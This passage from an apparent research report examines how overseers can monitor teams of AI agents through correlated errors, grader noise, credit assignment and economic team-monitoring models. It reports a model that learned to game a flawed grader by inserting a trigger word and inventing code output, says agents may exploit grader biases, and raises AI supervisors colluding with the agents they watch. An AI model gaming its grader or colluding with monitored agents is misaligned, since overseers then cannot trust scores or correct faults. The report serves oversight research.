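| 0.5 | 581 | 1,570 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 932 | 1,921 | 31 |

Some evidence supports the highest of these values. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. By the same formula, thirty such answers carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty agents' answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging could have reduced it by 74–79%.

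Three rounds of debate among the agents reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but barely changed the error the agents shared. An overseer who sees eight agents agree therefore learns little about whether they are right.

Mixing models lowers the correlation but doesn't remove it. Answers from different models in the same experiment had a correlation of 0.591. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1–0.3 it reports as typical for human forecasters. The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

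Using 0.9 unadjusted in the formula for a working group would be a mistake, though, because Fortuna and Bertalanič gave every agent the same question. Agents that divide up a project work on different problems, so their errors could be much less correlated. The correlation also came from the questions, since the errors left after subtracting a model's average error on each question were almost uncorrelated between teammates. That makes pairing more useful, because much of the shared error should cancel when the old and new groups do the same tasks, unless the change alters how the model handles them.

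### Random grading errors and errors that agents can exploit

Averaging removes the grader's error only if that error is random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automated graders. It defines an error as random if, for answers of the same true quality, the error is unrelated to the task or the answer. A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word, and a model can learn to produce that feature.

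Suppose a grader passes or fails each piece of work. It passes bad work at a rate $\rho^+$ and fails good work at a rate $\rho^-$. If the true share of good work is $q$ and the errors are random, the expected share of passes is

$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,q.$$

Random errors therefore make a real drop look smaller. With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, a 10-percentage-point fall in the share of work that is good appears as a 7-point fall, and the overseer needs about twice as many scores to detect it. The overseer can correct the size of the drop by subtracting $\rho^+$ from each pass rate and dividing by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar correction to training rewards. The correction requires knowing the error rates and does not reduce the noise.

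*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on arithmetic with a deliberately damaged grader. Moderate random errors slowed learning but made little difference to the final result. But when the grader passed every answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write something that looked like code and then make up the output. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader.

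The result depended on the trigger word. When it was "Certainly", the model mostly still did the arithmetic after the polite opening, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Almost every answer now passed, so the model had little left to learn from training. Egashira and colleagues also found that training can collapse even when the grader wrongly passes very few answers at the start, so an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to what will happen during training.

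Random errors can be harmful too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, while a Qwen model lost less than four points of accuracy at 40%.

A constant bias matters little to an overseer comparing scores over time, because it affects each score equally and cancels out. If agents exploit a bias, however, it grows as their behaviour changes, so the score can rise while the work gets worse. Shared rewards and shared weights can then spread this behaviour through the whole group.

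More graders won't necessarily solve this. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. In the averaged-score example, nine such judges would reduce the 1,130 scores to about 628, compared with 237 for nine independent judges. This estimate covers only random errors. If all nine judges overrate the same empty phrase, averaging their scores won't correct the error.

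### When a further signal is worth using

The overseer usually has more than the score, for example the agents' logs, their token use or the other groups' results. Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) gives the condition under which such extra information improves a contract based on the outcome alone. Economists call it the *informativeness principle*. A further signal $y$ has no value alongside the score $x$ if, once the score is known, the signal's distribution doesn't depend on the agent's action $a_i$:

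$$f(y \mid x, a_i) = f(y \mid x).$$

Otherwise the signal is worth using. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state the same condition using the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under different actions.

A log showing whether agent 3 ran its tests adds information about agent 3 beyond the group score, while a second copy of the score or a random number adds none. A review of agent 4 can also be informative about agent 3, because if the score is low and agent 4 did well, another agent is more likely to be at fault. In the detection formula, knowing one teammate's exact contribution every day removes $s^2$ from the variance and reduces the number of scores needed from 141 to about 125. Knowing all seven teammates' contributions reduces it to 31, the same number needed if the reviewers examined agent 3 directly.

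The principle can fail when the usual mathematical shortcut, which considers only small changes in effort, doesn't apply. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* examines these cases and finds that a signal with information about every relevant alternative is worthless only in rare coincidences. For the overseer, a bigger limitation is that the principle covers only whether a free signal has some value, while a review takes an hour that could go to another agent.

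Holmström's theorem is also about pay, and AI agents may not respond to pay as people do. But the statistical part of the theorem doesn't depend on motives. A log that helps reveal what a worker did would help just as much if the worker were a language model.

### Estimating each agent's contribution

Credit assignment estimates each agent's contribution by how the score would have changed if that agent had acted differently. For example, a group with one coder and two testers who both run the same test might score 12 if the coder and at least one tester do their work, 6 if only the coder does, and 0 if the coder doesn't.

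*Difference rewards* compare the actual score with the score after replacing one agent's action with a fixed default. If $G$ is the group score, $a$ the agents' actual actions, $a_{-i}$ the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $c_i$ the default, agent $i$'s credit is

$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i).$$

With "do nothing" as the default, the coder gets 12 points. Each tester gets zero, because the other one would have caught the fault. Yet removing both testers would lower the group's score by 6 points. Difference rewards therefore undervalue backups, and the credit depends on the chosen default. For a group of eight, difference rewards also require up to eight extra runs for each day's work, and more to average out the noise.

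A counterfactual baseline replaces the fixed default with what the agent usually does. The best-known version is COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A separate model, the critic, learns to predict the score $Q$ for any combination of actions, and the credit is

$$A_i = Q(a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, Q(a_{-i}, a_i'),$$

where $\pi_i(a_i')$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i'$. Suppose there is only one tester, and it runs the test 80% of the time. The expected score is then $0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 6 = 10.8$. The tester earns 1.2 points of credit for running the test and loses 4.8 for skipping it.

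COMA needs no further runs once the critic is accurate, but training an accurate critic is hard. As *COSAC* points out, the number of possible action combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Eight agents with four possible actions each have 65,536 combinations. For language models, each action is a whole message, so there are too many alternatives to list.

*Shapley values* deal with the redundant testers. They imagine the agents joining the group one at a time, record how much the score rises when each one joins, and average over every possible order:

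$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the whole group, $S$ is a set of agents that have already joined, and $v(S)$ is the score they would get. The coder receives 10 points and each tester receives 1, for a total of 12, the group's actual score. But an exact calculation for a group of eight could require 254 more versions of each day's work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* calls such methods "often computationally prohibitive" and uses comparisons that need less computation.

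*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes using Shapley values to train groups of language models as an open challenge. A few months later, *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combined a Shapley-style term with the shared reward and a reward for tool use. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the paper reported average improvements of 14.1% over other multi-agent methods. Because the reward had three parts, that figure doesn't show how much the Shapley term contributed.

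Replay runs the alternatives instead of predicting their results. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) return a group to the moment before one agent's message, substitute an alternative message, and let the later agents finish the job. They repeat this several times for each alternative and compare the average scores. The estimate is unbiased if the record contains everything that can affect what follows, or if the replay redraws the random parts. A database that changed in the meantime would break this condition. CREDIT's replays work because its short game has no such outside state.

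In a two-agent test, message rankings based on four replays per alternative had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on 16. Two separate sets of 16 had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A critic trained on the same data reached a correlation of 0.29. A two-agent team trained with this form of credit scored 82.8% on a mathematics test, compared with 74.5% under a method that gave both agents the same credit.

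Rankings were less consistent in larger groups. Chen and colleagues split the replays of the opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives alike. The correlation was 0.64 in the two-agent chain, 0.15 with five agents and 0.01 with ten. The main reason was that the opening message had little effect on the longest chain's final score, so there was hardly any difference to measure. A four-turn workflow still reached 0.46, so the number of steps isn't the only thing that matters.

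These tests used four alternatives with four replays each. If each of the 48 agents made only one decision a day, the same procedure would need 768 graded partial runs.

Chen and colleagues show that deleting an agent's message to see what happens gives biased credit whenever later agents would have read the message, because they now face a situation that normal work might never produce. More runs don't remove the bias. It shifts every alternative at one step by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking there, but it can distort the comparisons between agents that an overseer needs to decide whom to review.

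COSAC avoids further graded runs by using regression. It models the score as a sum of terms, one for each agent's action, and estimates those terms from many past runs. In a simulation with 16 agents, the average squared error of its credit estimates was one-thirtieth that of the shared reward. But the actions have to vary. If two agents always run their tests on the same days, the regression can estimate only their combined effect, not each agent's share.

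Adding up a separate term for each agent also leaves out the effects of teamwork. In a game where the reward depended on how two agents' choices matched, separate terms explained 18% of the variation in new data, and adding terms for pairs of agents raised this to 64%. In a coding test, COSAC learned faster on average than training with a shared reward, but one of the ten tasks produced 81% of the gain, and the two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs. Individual credit isn't always necessary for training, since Avalon-M1's agents improved without it, but an overseer who wants to know which agent is at fault is more likely to need it.

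### Learning from labels attached only to groups

A related field, *learning from label proportions*, studies how to predict the labels of individual examples from their features when only the total or average label of each group is known. An overseer could apply this to agents by treating each agent's log as an example. The features might include which tools the agent used and whether it ran a test, and the group total would be the number of faulty contributions.

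*Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can get close to the best possible individual predictions from group labels alone, given enough groups. One such method estimates an agent's faults by subtracting the number expected from the rest of its group. Suppose 10% of all contributions are faulty and a randomly assembled group of eight has three faults. The other seven agents would produce 0.7 faults on average, so the estimate for any one agent is $3 - 0.7 = 2.3$ faults.

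That value is impossible for one agent, which has either zero faults or one in this example, but the estimate is correct when averaged over many random groups. With a fault rate of $p$, the other agents add noise with variance $(n-1)p(1-p)$, so larger groups give noisier estimates. The proofs in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (2023) contain a similar noise term that grows with group size. The correction also requires that groups be assembled at random. If careless agents tend to end up together, subtracting the average rate for the other seven gives the wrong answer.

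Predicting group totals well is easier than judging individual contributions. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014) finds that the number of groups needed to predict totals well grows at most logarithmically with group size. But a predictor can get every total right while mislabeling every contribution. This would happen if every group contained four good contributions and four faulty ones, and the predictor swapped the two labels.

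The composition of the groups can prevent such mistakes. Suppose half of the 48 agents run model A and half run model B, and the overseer wants to know which model does better work. If every group has four of each, all six groups have the same expected score whichever model is better, so the overseer can't learn the answer from any number of scores. If three groups have five A agents and three B agents, and the other three have the reverse, the expected scores of the two kinds of group differ by twice the gap between the models. If three groups have only A agents and three have only B agents, the expected scores differ by eight times the gap.

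If the noise stayed the same, the fully separated groups would need one-sixteenth as many days as the five-and-three groups. The saving would probably be smaller, because agents running the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The comparison would fail if the A groups got the harder work.

Estimating all 48 agents separately requires changing the groups over time, because fixed groups give the overseer only six totals. Suppose the overseer reshuffles the agents every day, the grader is perfect, and each agent contributes exactly the same amount every day. The first day's scores supply six independent equations. Each later day adds at most five, since its six scores must add up to the same total as the first day's. Even under these ideal conditions, it would take at least ten days to solve for 48 unknowns.

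## Choosing which agents share a score and who reviews them

An overseer might change the groups to learn more from their scores, but grouping also affects how much each agent gains by working. An agent in a group of two depends on fewer others for its score than an agent in a group of eight. Economists have worked out how to form such groups and assign their members to reviewers, mostly for paid workers, but their answers depend heavily on what they assume about those workers.

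### One score for each group

*Monitoring Teams* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2024) studies how a principal should divide agents into groups when it can obtain only a limited number of group scores. Each agent $i$ has one task and can work, at a cost of $c_i$, or shirk at no cost. The task succeeds with probability $p_1$ if the agent works and a lower probability $p_0$ if it shirks, independently of the other tasks. The principal puts every agent in exactly one group. A group gets a good score if all its tasks succeed and a bad score otherwise.

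The principal promises agent $i$ a bonus $b_i$ for a good score and pays nothing for a bad one. The agents have *limited liability*, meaning that payments to them can't be negative. They are also risk-neutral, so they care only about their average payoff. The principal wants to get all of them to work while keeping its expected cost as low as possible.

Suppose there are four agents and the principal can obtain two scores. A task succeeds 80% of the time if its agent works and 40% of the time if it shirks. Working lowers the payoff of agents 1 and 2 by one point each, and of agents 3 and 4 by two points each. The principal pairs agent 1 with agent 3 and agent 2 with agent 4.

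The principal could settle for making work one equilibrium among several. It then only has to ensure that each agent prefers to work when it expects everyone else to. In a group of $n$ agents, the smallest bonus that does this is

$$b_i = \frac{p_1}{p_1-p_0}\cdot\frac{c_i}{p_1^{\,n}}.$$

Agent 1 needs a bonus of 3.125 points and agent 3 needs 6.25. Each pair gets a good score 64% of the time when both agents work, so the expected payments are 2 and 4 points, and the total for all four agents is 12. The chance of a good score, $p_1^{\,n}$, cancels out of the expected payment, so the total is the same however the principal groups the agents, even if each agent has a separate score. Halac and colleagues note that this agrees with Holmström's result that, for risk-neutral agents, seeing total output is enough.

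As with Holmström's group penalty, though, both agents shirking is also an equilibrium. If agent 3 shirks, agent 1 can raise the chance of a good score only from 16% to 32% by working. It gains 0.5 points from the better chance and loses 1 point to the effort. If agent 1 shirks, agent 3 gains 1 point from working and loses 2 to the effort.

*Unique implementation* means setting rewards so that everyone working is the only equilibrium. Halac and colleagues show that the principal has to put the agents of each group in an order. The first must be willing to work even if all the others shirk, the second must be willing to work if only the first does, and so on. The agent in position $j$ then needs

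$$b_j = \frac{p_1}{p_1-p_0}\cdot\frac{c_j}{p_1^{\,n}}\cdot\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{n-j}.$$

The last factor compensates the agent for the risk that those after it will shirk. In the example, it doubles agent 1's bonus to 6.25 and leaves agent 3's unchanged. Agent 1 now has no reason to shirk whatever agent 3 does, so agent 3 can rely on agent 1 to work. At exactly these amounts the agents are indifferent, so the principal has to pay slightly more. The two pairs together cost 16 points instead of 12.

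Because the factor multiplies the cost of effort, the principal saves by putting low-cost agents first. Reversing the order in the first pair would raise the principal's cost from 8 points to 10.

The idea comes from Eyal Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004), in which the whole team has one score. Winter shows that identical workers should get different pay when their efforts complement each other. With the success rates above, four identical agents that each have an effort cost of 1 and share one score would receive expected payments of 16, 8, 4 and 2 points. The total is 30, compared with 8 if the principal only needs everyone working to be one possible equilibrium. The first agent gets more than the others, despite doing the same work, because this is the cheapest way to remove their doubts about whether it will work.

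### Small, equal and mixed groups

The table shows the principal's expected cost under unique implementation for different groupings of the four agents. In the last column, the effort cost of agents 3 and 4 is 4 instead of 2.

| Groups | High cost is 2 | High cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 36 | 48 |
| 1, 2 and 3 together; 4 alone | 20 | 28 |
| 1 with 2; 3 with 4 | 18 | 30 |
| 1 with 3; 2 with 4 | 16 | 24 |
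| Each agent alone (needs four scores) | 12 | 20 |

The principal should use every available score. Splitting a group means each agent depends on fewer colleagues, and it never increases anyone's risk. This is the main difference from the weaker requirement, under which further scores had no value.

Groups should also be as equal in size as possible. The compensation factor grows exponentially with group size, so an extra agent adds more cost to a large group than to a small one. Halac and colleagues prove this by moving the lowest-cost agent out of the larger group. That agent was first in the order and can be first in its new group too, so its own risk falls and no other agent's risk changes. With identical agents and the success rates above, groups of nine and seven would cost 25% more than two groups of eight.

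If agents differ in their effort costs, each group should contain a mix of low-cost and high-cost agents. In the running example of 48 agents and six scores, the principal would rank the agents by effort cost and assign one of the six lowest-cost agents to each group, then one of the next six, and so on until each group had eight members. High-cost agents require the most compensation for risk, so this arrangement groups each of them with lower-cost agents whose effort the principal has already secured.

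Sometimes the work itself limits who can share a score. Halac and colleagues give the example of hiring. An organisation can judge the quality of the interview pool and then of the people hired from it, but it can't score the advertising and the final offers together while leaving out the steps between. Their model places the agents along a line and requires every group to consist of consecutive agents.

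With the four agents in numerical order, the principal can no longer pair 1 with 3. If the high cost is 2, it does best with two pairs. If the high cost is 4, it does better to put agents 1, 2 and 3 together and score agent 4 alone. The switch happens when

$$c_H > \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}+1\right)c_L,$$

which here means a high cost above 3. More generally, if costs rise along the line, the groups never get larger as costs go up. High-cost agents therefore tend to end up in smaller groups, where the principal watches them more closely and pays them less above their costs. This happens only because the principal can't mix the groups freely.

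Halac and colleagues cite as evidence a study by Adhvaryu and colleagues (2020) of an Indian garment manufacturer. The company tended to match stronger managers with weaker workers, although pairing stronger managers with stronger workers would have raised revenue. Managers said in a survey that this helped every team meet a minimum standard. The matching fits the theory, but the managers explained it by performance standards, not by workers' doubts about each other.

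Grouping matters more when shirking greatly lowers an agent's chance of success. If agents succeed 80% of the time when they work and 40% when they shirk, eight identical agents sharing a score cost the principal about 32 times as much under unique implementation as under the weaker requirement. With rates of 99% and 90%, they cost only 43% more. In the model, one failed task spoils the whole score. If a group can instead succeed despite a few failures, an agent may gain little from working when most of the others already do. Halac and colleagues find no general rule for grouping agents that differ in how often they succeed.

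This model limits the number of scores, and a score for eight agents counts the same as a score for one. Human review takes time in proportion to the work read, so reviewing eight agents takes about eight times as long as reviewing one. The closest thing to a review in the model is therefore a score for a group of one. If the overseer scored two agents from each group individually every day, and the grader could score the other six without those two, the total cost in the 80% and 40% case would fall by about three-quarters.

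Random reviews could do even better. Suppose the overseer picks 12 of the 48 agents at random after they have all finished, and pays a bonus to each one whose task succeeded. An agent with an effort cost of 1 then needs a bonus of 10 points, which it gets 20% of the time if it works. Its expected payment is 2 points, the same as under the weaker requirement, and doesn't depend on what the other agents do.

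Halac and colleagues recognise this possibility but doubt that it is useful, because the draw must come after the agents act or stay hidden from them, and organisations usually have to set up their performance measures beforehand. This objection is weaker for AI agents that leave complete logs, since reviewers can choose which logs to read after the work is done.

*Non-monitoring Monitoring in Teams* (Park and Song, 2025) describes another way to secure effort, which is to offer agents large bonuses for reporting free-riders. Wages and bonuses both depend on the team succeeding. An agent that expects its colleagues to shirk then prefers to work and monitor them, so in equilibrium no agent shirks or has to monitor.

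### One reviewer per agent, or several

Once people review agents individually, the overseer also has to decide who reviews which agent. *Monitoring in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldenius, Melumad and Ziv, 2002) compares two ways to assign reviewers. Each reviewer concentrates on one agent in *focused review*, but spreads the same number of observations over several agents in *dispersed review*.

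The simplest version has two agents and two reviewers, and each reviewer makes two observations. Each observation equals the observed agent's effort plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$. Errors by the same reviewer have covariance $\rho$, while errors by different reviewers are independent. The reviewers are honest and need no incentives.

The principal wants the same effort $a$ from both agents and pays them by a linear formula, which adds a fixed amount to a weighted sum of the observations. The agents are risk-averse, so the principal has to pay them more on average if their pay is noisy. This extra cost per agent is

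$$\frac{\eta a^2}{4}\,V,$$

where $\eta$ measures risk aversion and $V$ depends on who reviews whom:

$$V_{\text{focused}} = \sigma^2+\rho, \qquad V_{\text{dispersed}} = \sigma^2-\frac{\rho^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Focused review costs more whenever $\rho$ is positive. A reviewer who is too strict the first time is probably too strict the second time, so the second observation adds less information. Dispersed review gives each agent two reviewers whose errors are independent. It also lets the principal compare agents. If a reviewer marked agent 2 lower than expected, the principal can infer that the reviewer may be strict and adjust agent 1's mark upwards. This adjustment accounts for the term $\rho^2/\sigma^2$.

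When $\rho$ is negative, a reviewer's errors tend to cancel out, and focused review benefits because it combines them for the same agent. Comparing agents still helps under dispersed review, but less. When $\rho = 0$, both arrangements cost the same.

Baldenius and colleagues suggest that negative correlation may arise when a reviewer divides credit for one joint product, because overstating one agent's share understates the other's. This gives focused review weak support, because a reviewer who looks at only one agent has no credit to divide, yet the model assumes that $\rho$ stays the same whichever agents the reviewer looks at. Positive correlation is easier to imagine in practice, because a habitually strict or lenient reviewer produces it whether or not review is focused.

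Errors can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to the reviewer. One agent may have bad luck throughout, or a difficult market may affect both agents in one region. In the two-agent case, these correlations change how much the choice of arrangement matters but never which arrangement is better.

An overseer who pays no bonuses can use the same reasoning. If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the average of two observations of one agent has a variance of 0.75 under focused review and 0.5 under dispersed review. The difference between the two agents has a variance of 1.5 under focused review and 0.5 under dispersed review. The average of both agents has the same variance under either arrangement. So dispersed review is most useful for telling agents apart.

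Under dispersed review, each agent in the running example's four-day rotation would have a different reviewer each time. This might take extra time, because a new reviewer may have to learn what the agent is working on. The model doesn't include that extra time.

### What reviewers report

Dispersed review works only if reviewers report on each agent separately. If a reviewer reads the logs of agents 1 and 2 and reports only "three faults", the overseer can't tell whose faults they were or use one agent's result to adjust the other's. With one total per reviewer, $V$ for dispersed review rises to $2(\sigma^2+\rho)$, twice the value for focused review. Baldenius and colleagues prove that focused review is then best whatever the correlation.

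In this model, combining all the reviewers' observations of an agent into a single total loses nothing, because the principal would have weighted those observations equally anyway and can still compare the agents' totals. The principal therefore prefers one total per agent to one total per reviewer, provided that both are equally easy to collect and the reviewers are honest. This preference could reverse if reviewers might do agents favours.

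The principal can also pay the pair as a team. The agents observe each other's effort, make binding agreements and share the risk, which reduces $V$ to $(\sigma^2+\rho)/2$. The table compares the values of $V$ when $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| $\rho$ | Focused | Dispersed, separate reports | Dispersed, one total per reviewer | Team pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
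| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 0.36 | 3.60 | 0.90 |

Team pay is cheapest until $\rho$ reaches $\sigma^2/2$. Above that, comparing the agents removes so much of the reviewers' shared error that individual pay with dispersed review is cheaper. A principal that can use team pay and separate reports therefore has no reason to combine individual pay with focused review.

So far each agent has had the same number of observations. Baldenius and colleagues show that this is right for identical agents, because each further observation of the same agent is worth less than the one before. If the agents differ, agent $i$'s share should be proportional to $a_i\sigma_i$, its required effort times the standard deviation of its observations. For example, if two agents require the same effort but one's observations have twice the standard deviation, that agent should get two-thirds of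 the observations.

Random assignment can also save money. Suppose the principal has one reviewer who can make two observations. Under a fixed plan, the reviewer observes each of two agents once. Under a random plan, the reviewer observes one randomly drawn agent twice, and the principal pays that agent by performance and the other a flat wage. The two plans cost the same if they use the same bonus rate. But under the random plan, the principal can then lower the bonus rate and make being observed less attractive than not being observed. A risk-averse agent values extra money more when it is worse off, so a smaller bonus is enough to motivate it.

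In this plan, review is a threat rather than a chance to earn more. The saving depends on risk aversion and the restriction to linear pay. Baldenius and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found no value in randomising contracts when the principal could use the best possible pay formula and the monitoring technology was fixed.

### Agents that doubt each other

*Monitoring Team Members* (Camboni and Porcellacchia, 2025) combines the group score with evidence about individuals. A firm sees whether its team succeeded and gets a signal about each worker that is correct with probability $p$. The team succeeds with probability $F(x)$ when $x$ of its members work. As in the model of Halac and colleagues, workers are risk-neutral, payments can't be negative, and the firm wants everyone to work even if they don't trust each other to.

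If the workers trusted each other, the firm would pay a worker a bonus only when both the worker's own signal and the team result were good. This rule uses all the available evidence, as Holmström's informativeness principle recommends. But a worker who expects colleagues to shirk would then expect to miss the bonus even by working hard.

The firm can remove this doubt by paying some workers on their own signals alone. Camboni and Porcellacchia call these workers insulated. The firm has to pay an insulated worker more than a trusting one, because it ignores the information the team result gives about that worker's effort. But the rest of the team can count on that worker, so the firm doesn't have to pay them as much to offset their doubts.

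Suppose three workers each have an effort cost of 1, and their signals are correct 80% of the time. Suppose also that the team succeeds with probability 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% when none, one, two or three of them work. The formulas in the working paper give these expected costs.

| How the firm pays the three workers | Total cost |
|---|---|
| All need a good team result, and they trust each other | 3.43 |
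| All need a good team result, and they may not trust each other | 8.00 |
| All insulated | 4.00 |
| Two insulated, one who also needs a good team result | 3.81 |

The last plan is the cheapest one that works without trust. It ignores the team result for two of the three workers. The number of insulated workers is the largest $s$ for which

$$\frac{2p-1}{p} > \frac{F(s)-F(s-1)}{F(n)-F(s-1)}.$$

The number of insulated workers increases with the accuracy of the individual signals. If the signals were correct only 55% of the time, the firm in the example would insulate one worker instead of two. At least one worker remains tied to the team result as long as the signals are imperfect. For a given accuracy and $F$, larger teams need at least as many insulated workers as smaller ones.

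Camboni and Porcellacchia think distrust could explain why more companies pay individual bonuses than team bonuses. They cite a 2019 Payscale report in which over 70% of American firms used variable pay, and about 90% of those paid individual bonuses while only 28% paid team bonuses. Another possible reason is that individual bonuses are easier to explain to staff.

The 2023 working paper also lets the firm choose how accurately to monitor each worker. If the workers trust each other, the firm monitors identical workers equally. If they might not trust each other, it monitors the insulated workers more closely because their pay depends entirely on their own signals. The firm may therefore monitor workers differently even when they are identical. The abstract of the published version, *Monitoring Team Members*, mentions that pay can ignore team results but doesn't mention this finding, so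 the evidence for it comes mainly from the working paper.

Workers who trust each other prefer their own effort to be hard to monitor, because the firm has to pay more to motivate someone it can't see clearly. If they distrust each other and their efforts complement each other strongly enough, they compete to be visible, because the firm gives more visible workers better contracts. This competition eliminates the gain, and the workers end up with the same low payoff they would have had with trust.

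### Choosing the number of AI agents

Ray's *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (2025) applies this kind of theory to AI and lets the designer choose the team's size as well as its rewards. Each of $n$ identical agents uses resources $e_i$ at a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}ce_i^2$. The designer sees only a joint measure of performance, the sum of the $e_i$ plus an error with variance $G(n)\sigma^2$. Ray assumes that $G$ grows more than proportionally with $n$.

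The agents are risk-averse and receive a fixed amount plus $b$ times the joint measure. If a unit of output is worth $q$, the best reward rate for a given team size is

$$b(n) = \frac{q}{1+\eta c\,G(n)\sigma^2}.$$

A larger team is harder to measure, so it should have weaker rewards. The designer's profit is $nq\,b(n)/2c$, and it is highest when

$$n\,G'(n)-G(n) = \frac{1}{\eta c\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose $G(n) = n^2$ and the best team has eight agents. If the measurement variance quadruples, the best team shrinks to four, but the reward rate stays at $q/2$. If the designer kept all eight agents, it would have to cut the rate to $q/5$. Ray concludes that designers should respond to a noisier environment by changing the team's size and keeping its rewards unchanged.

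Ray overstates this result by calling it general in the abstract. The reward rate stays exactly constant only if $G$ is a power function, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For other functions that satisfy Ray's assumptions, adjusting the team's size reduces the change in the reward rate but doesn't eliminate it.

Whether this model has a best team size also depends on whether agents' errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the variance of their total grows only in proportion to $n$, and a larger team is always more profitable because the only cost of adding an agent is its pay. If the errors are correlated, the variance includes a term in $n^2$, and the best team is finite. Shared mistakes among copies of one model are therefore a reason to keep groups small, even if each copy works well alone.

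Ray also considers an AI supervisor that spends resources to make the joint measure more accurate. A better supervisor makes larger teams worthwhile, and the best supervisors should oversee the best workers. If measurement gets noisier, the designer gives the supervisor weaker incentives, because the team has shrunk and needs less supervision. The supervisor may do too little, but it doesn't lie. Ray illustrates these results with numerical simulations and leaves tests on real AI systems to future work.

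### Which assumptions fit trained agents

The four models make different assumptions about the agents and the monitoring.

| Model | Effort cost | Attitude to risk | Pay | Monitoring | Does a colleague's shirking weaken incentives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halac and colleagues | Fixed cost of working, may differ by agent | Neutral | Never negative | Accurate report on whether all tasks succeeded | Yes |
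| Baldenius and colleagues | Rises with effort | Averse | Linear | Honest reviewers with noisy observations | No |
| Camboni and Porcellacchia | Fixed cost of working, same for all | Neutral | Never negative | Team result and noisy individual signals | Yes |
| Ray | Rises with resources used | Averse | Linear | Noisy joint measure, optional AI supervisor | No |

Effort costs have the clearest counterpart, which is the training penalty for using tokens. An overseer can measure token use and rank the 48 agents by it, and mixing the groups requires only that ranking. Unlike an employer, a trainer can also reduce effort costs directly by changing the penalty.

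Risk aversion is harder to justify. Ray suggests that it could represent a preference for safety, or the danger that a very low payoff exhausts an agent's budget and shuts it down. The second interpretation could apply to agents that have budgets, but standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it gives an agent no reason to accept a lower average for less variation. The results of Baldenius and colleagues on team pay and random assignment are therefore weak evidence about AI agents. Their results on focused and dispersed review are more applicable, because the same variances determine how accurately the overseer can judge an agent.

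Limited liability has no fixed counterpart either, since a training reward can be negative. More importantly, the trainer spends nothing on rewards. By contrast, the principal in three of the models aims to pay as little as possible, and in Ray's, pay is subtracted from profit. Suppose eight identical agents each succeed 80% of the time if they work and 40% if they shirk, with an effort cost of 1. Getting one agent to work while the other seven shirk would take a bonus of about 1,526 points. A trainer could set a reward that large, though no employer would pay it.

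However, a large number doesn't make the reward easier to learn from. If the other seven agents shirk, the eighth raises the chance of a good score only from about 0.07% to 0.13% by working. Even then, the group would succeed about once in 760 attempts, so training would rarely have a success to reinforce. Smaller groups would help here because they make each agent's effort more visible in the score, which is not the reason they help in the theory.

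The assumption that monitors are honest may be reasonable for human reviewers, although honest people still make mistakes. It is less safe for AI supervisors, which might collude with the agents they monitor.

AI agents may also doubt one another, which would be consistent with Claude Opus 4.8 making fewer queries in larger groups in Malenfant's game. But agents that share weights differ from the workers in these models, because training changes all the agents together. That could move a group out of a state in which everyone shirks, or into one.

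### Where the models disagree

Halac and colleagues recommend equal groups, and Baldenius and colleagues recommend equal numbers of observations for identical agents, but Camboni and Porcellacchia recommend watching some identical workers more closely than others. The recommendations differ because one worker's reliability affects the others differently in each model. In Camboni and Porcellacchia's model, everyone belongs to the same team and is paid based on its result, so securing one worker's effort reassures the rest. In the model of Halac and colleagues, an agent's pay depends only on its own group, so watching one group closely does nothing for the other groups. Agents in the model of Baldenius and colleagues don't need reassurance, because the level of effort that is best for them is the same whatever their colleagues do.

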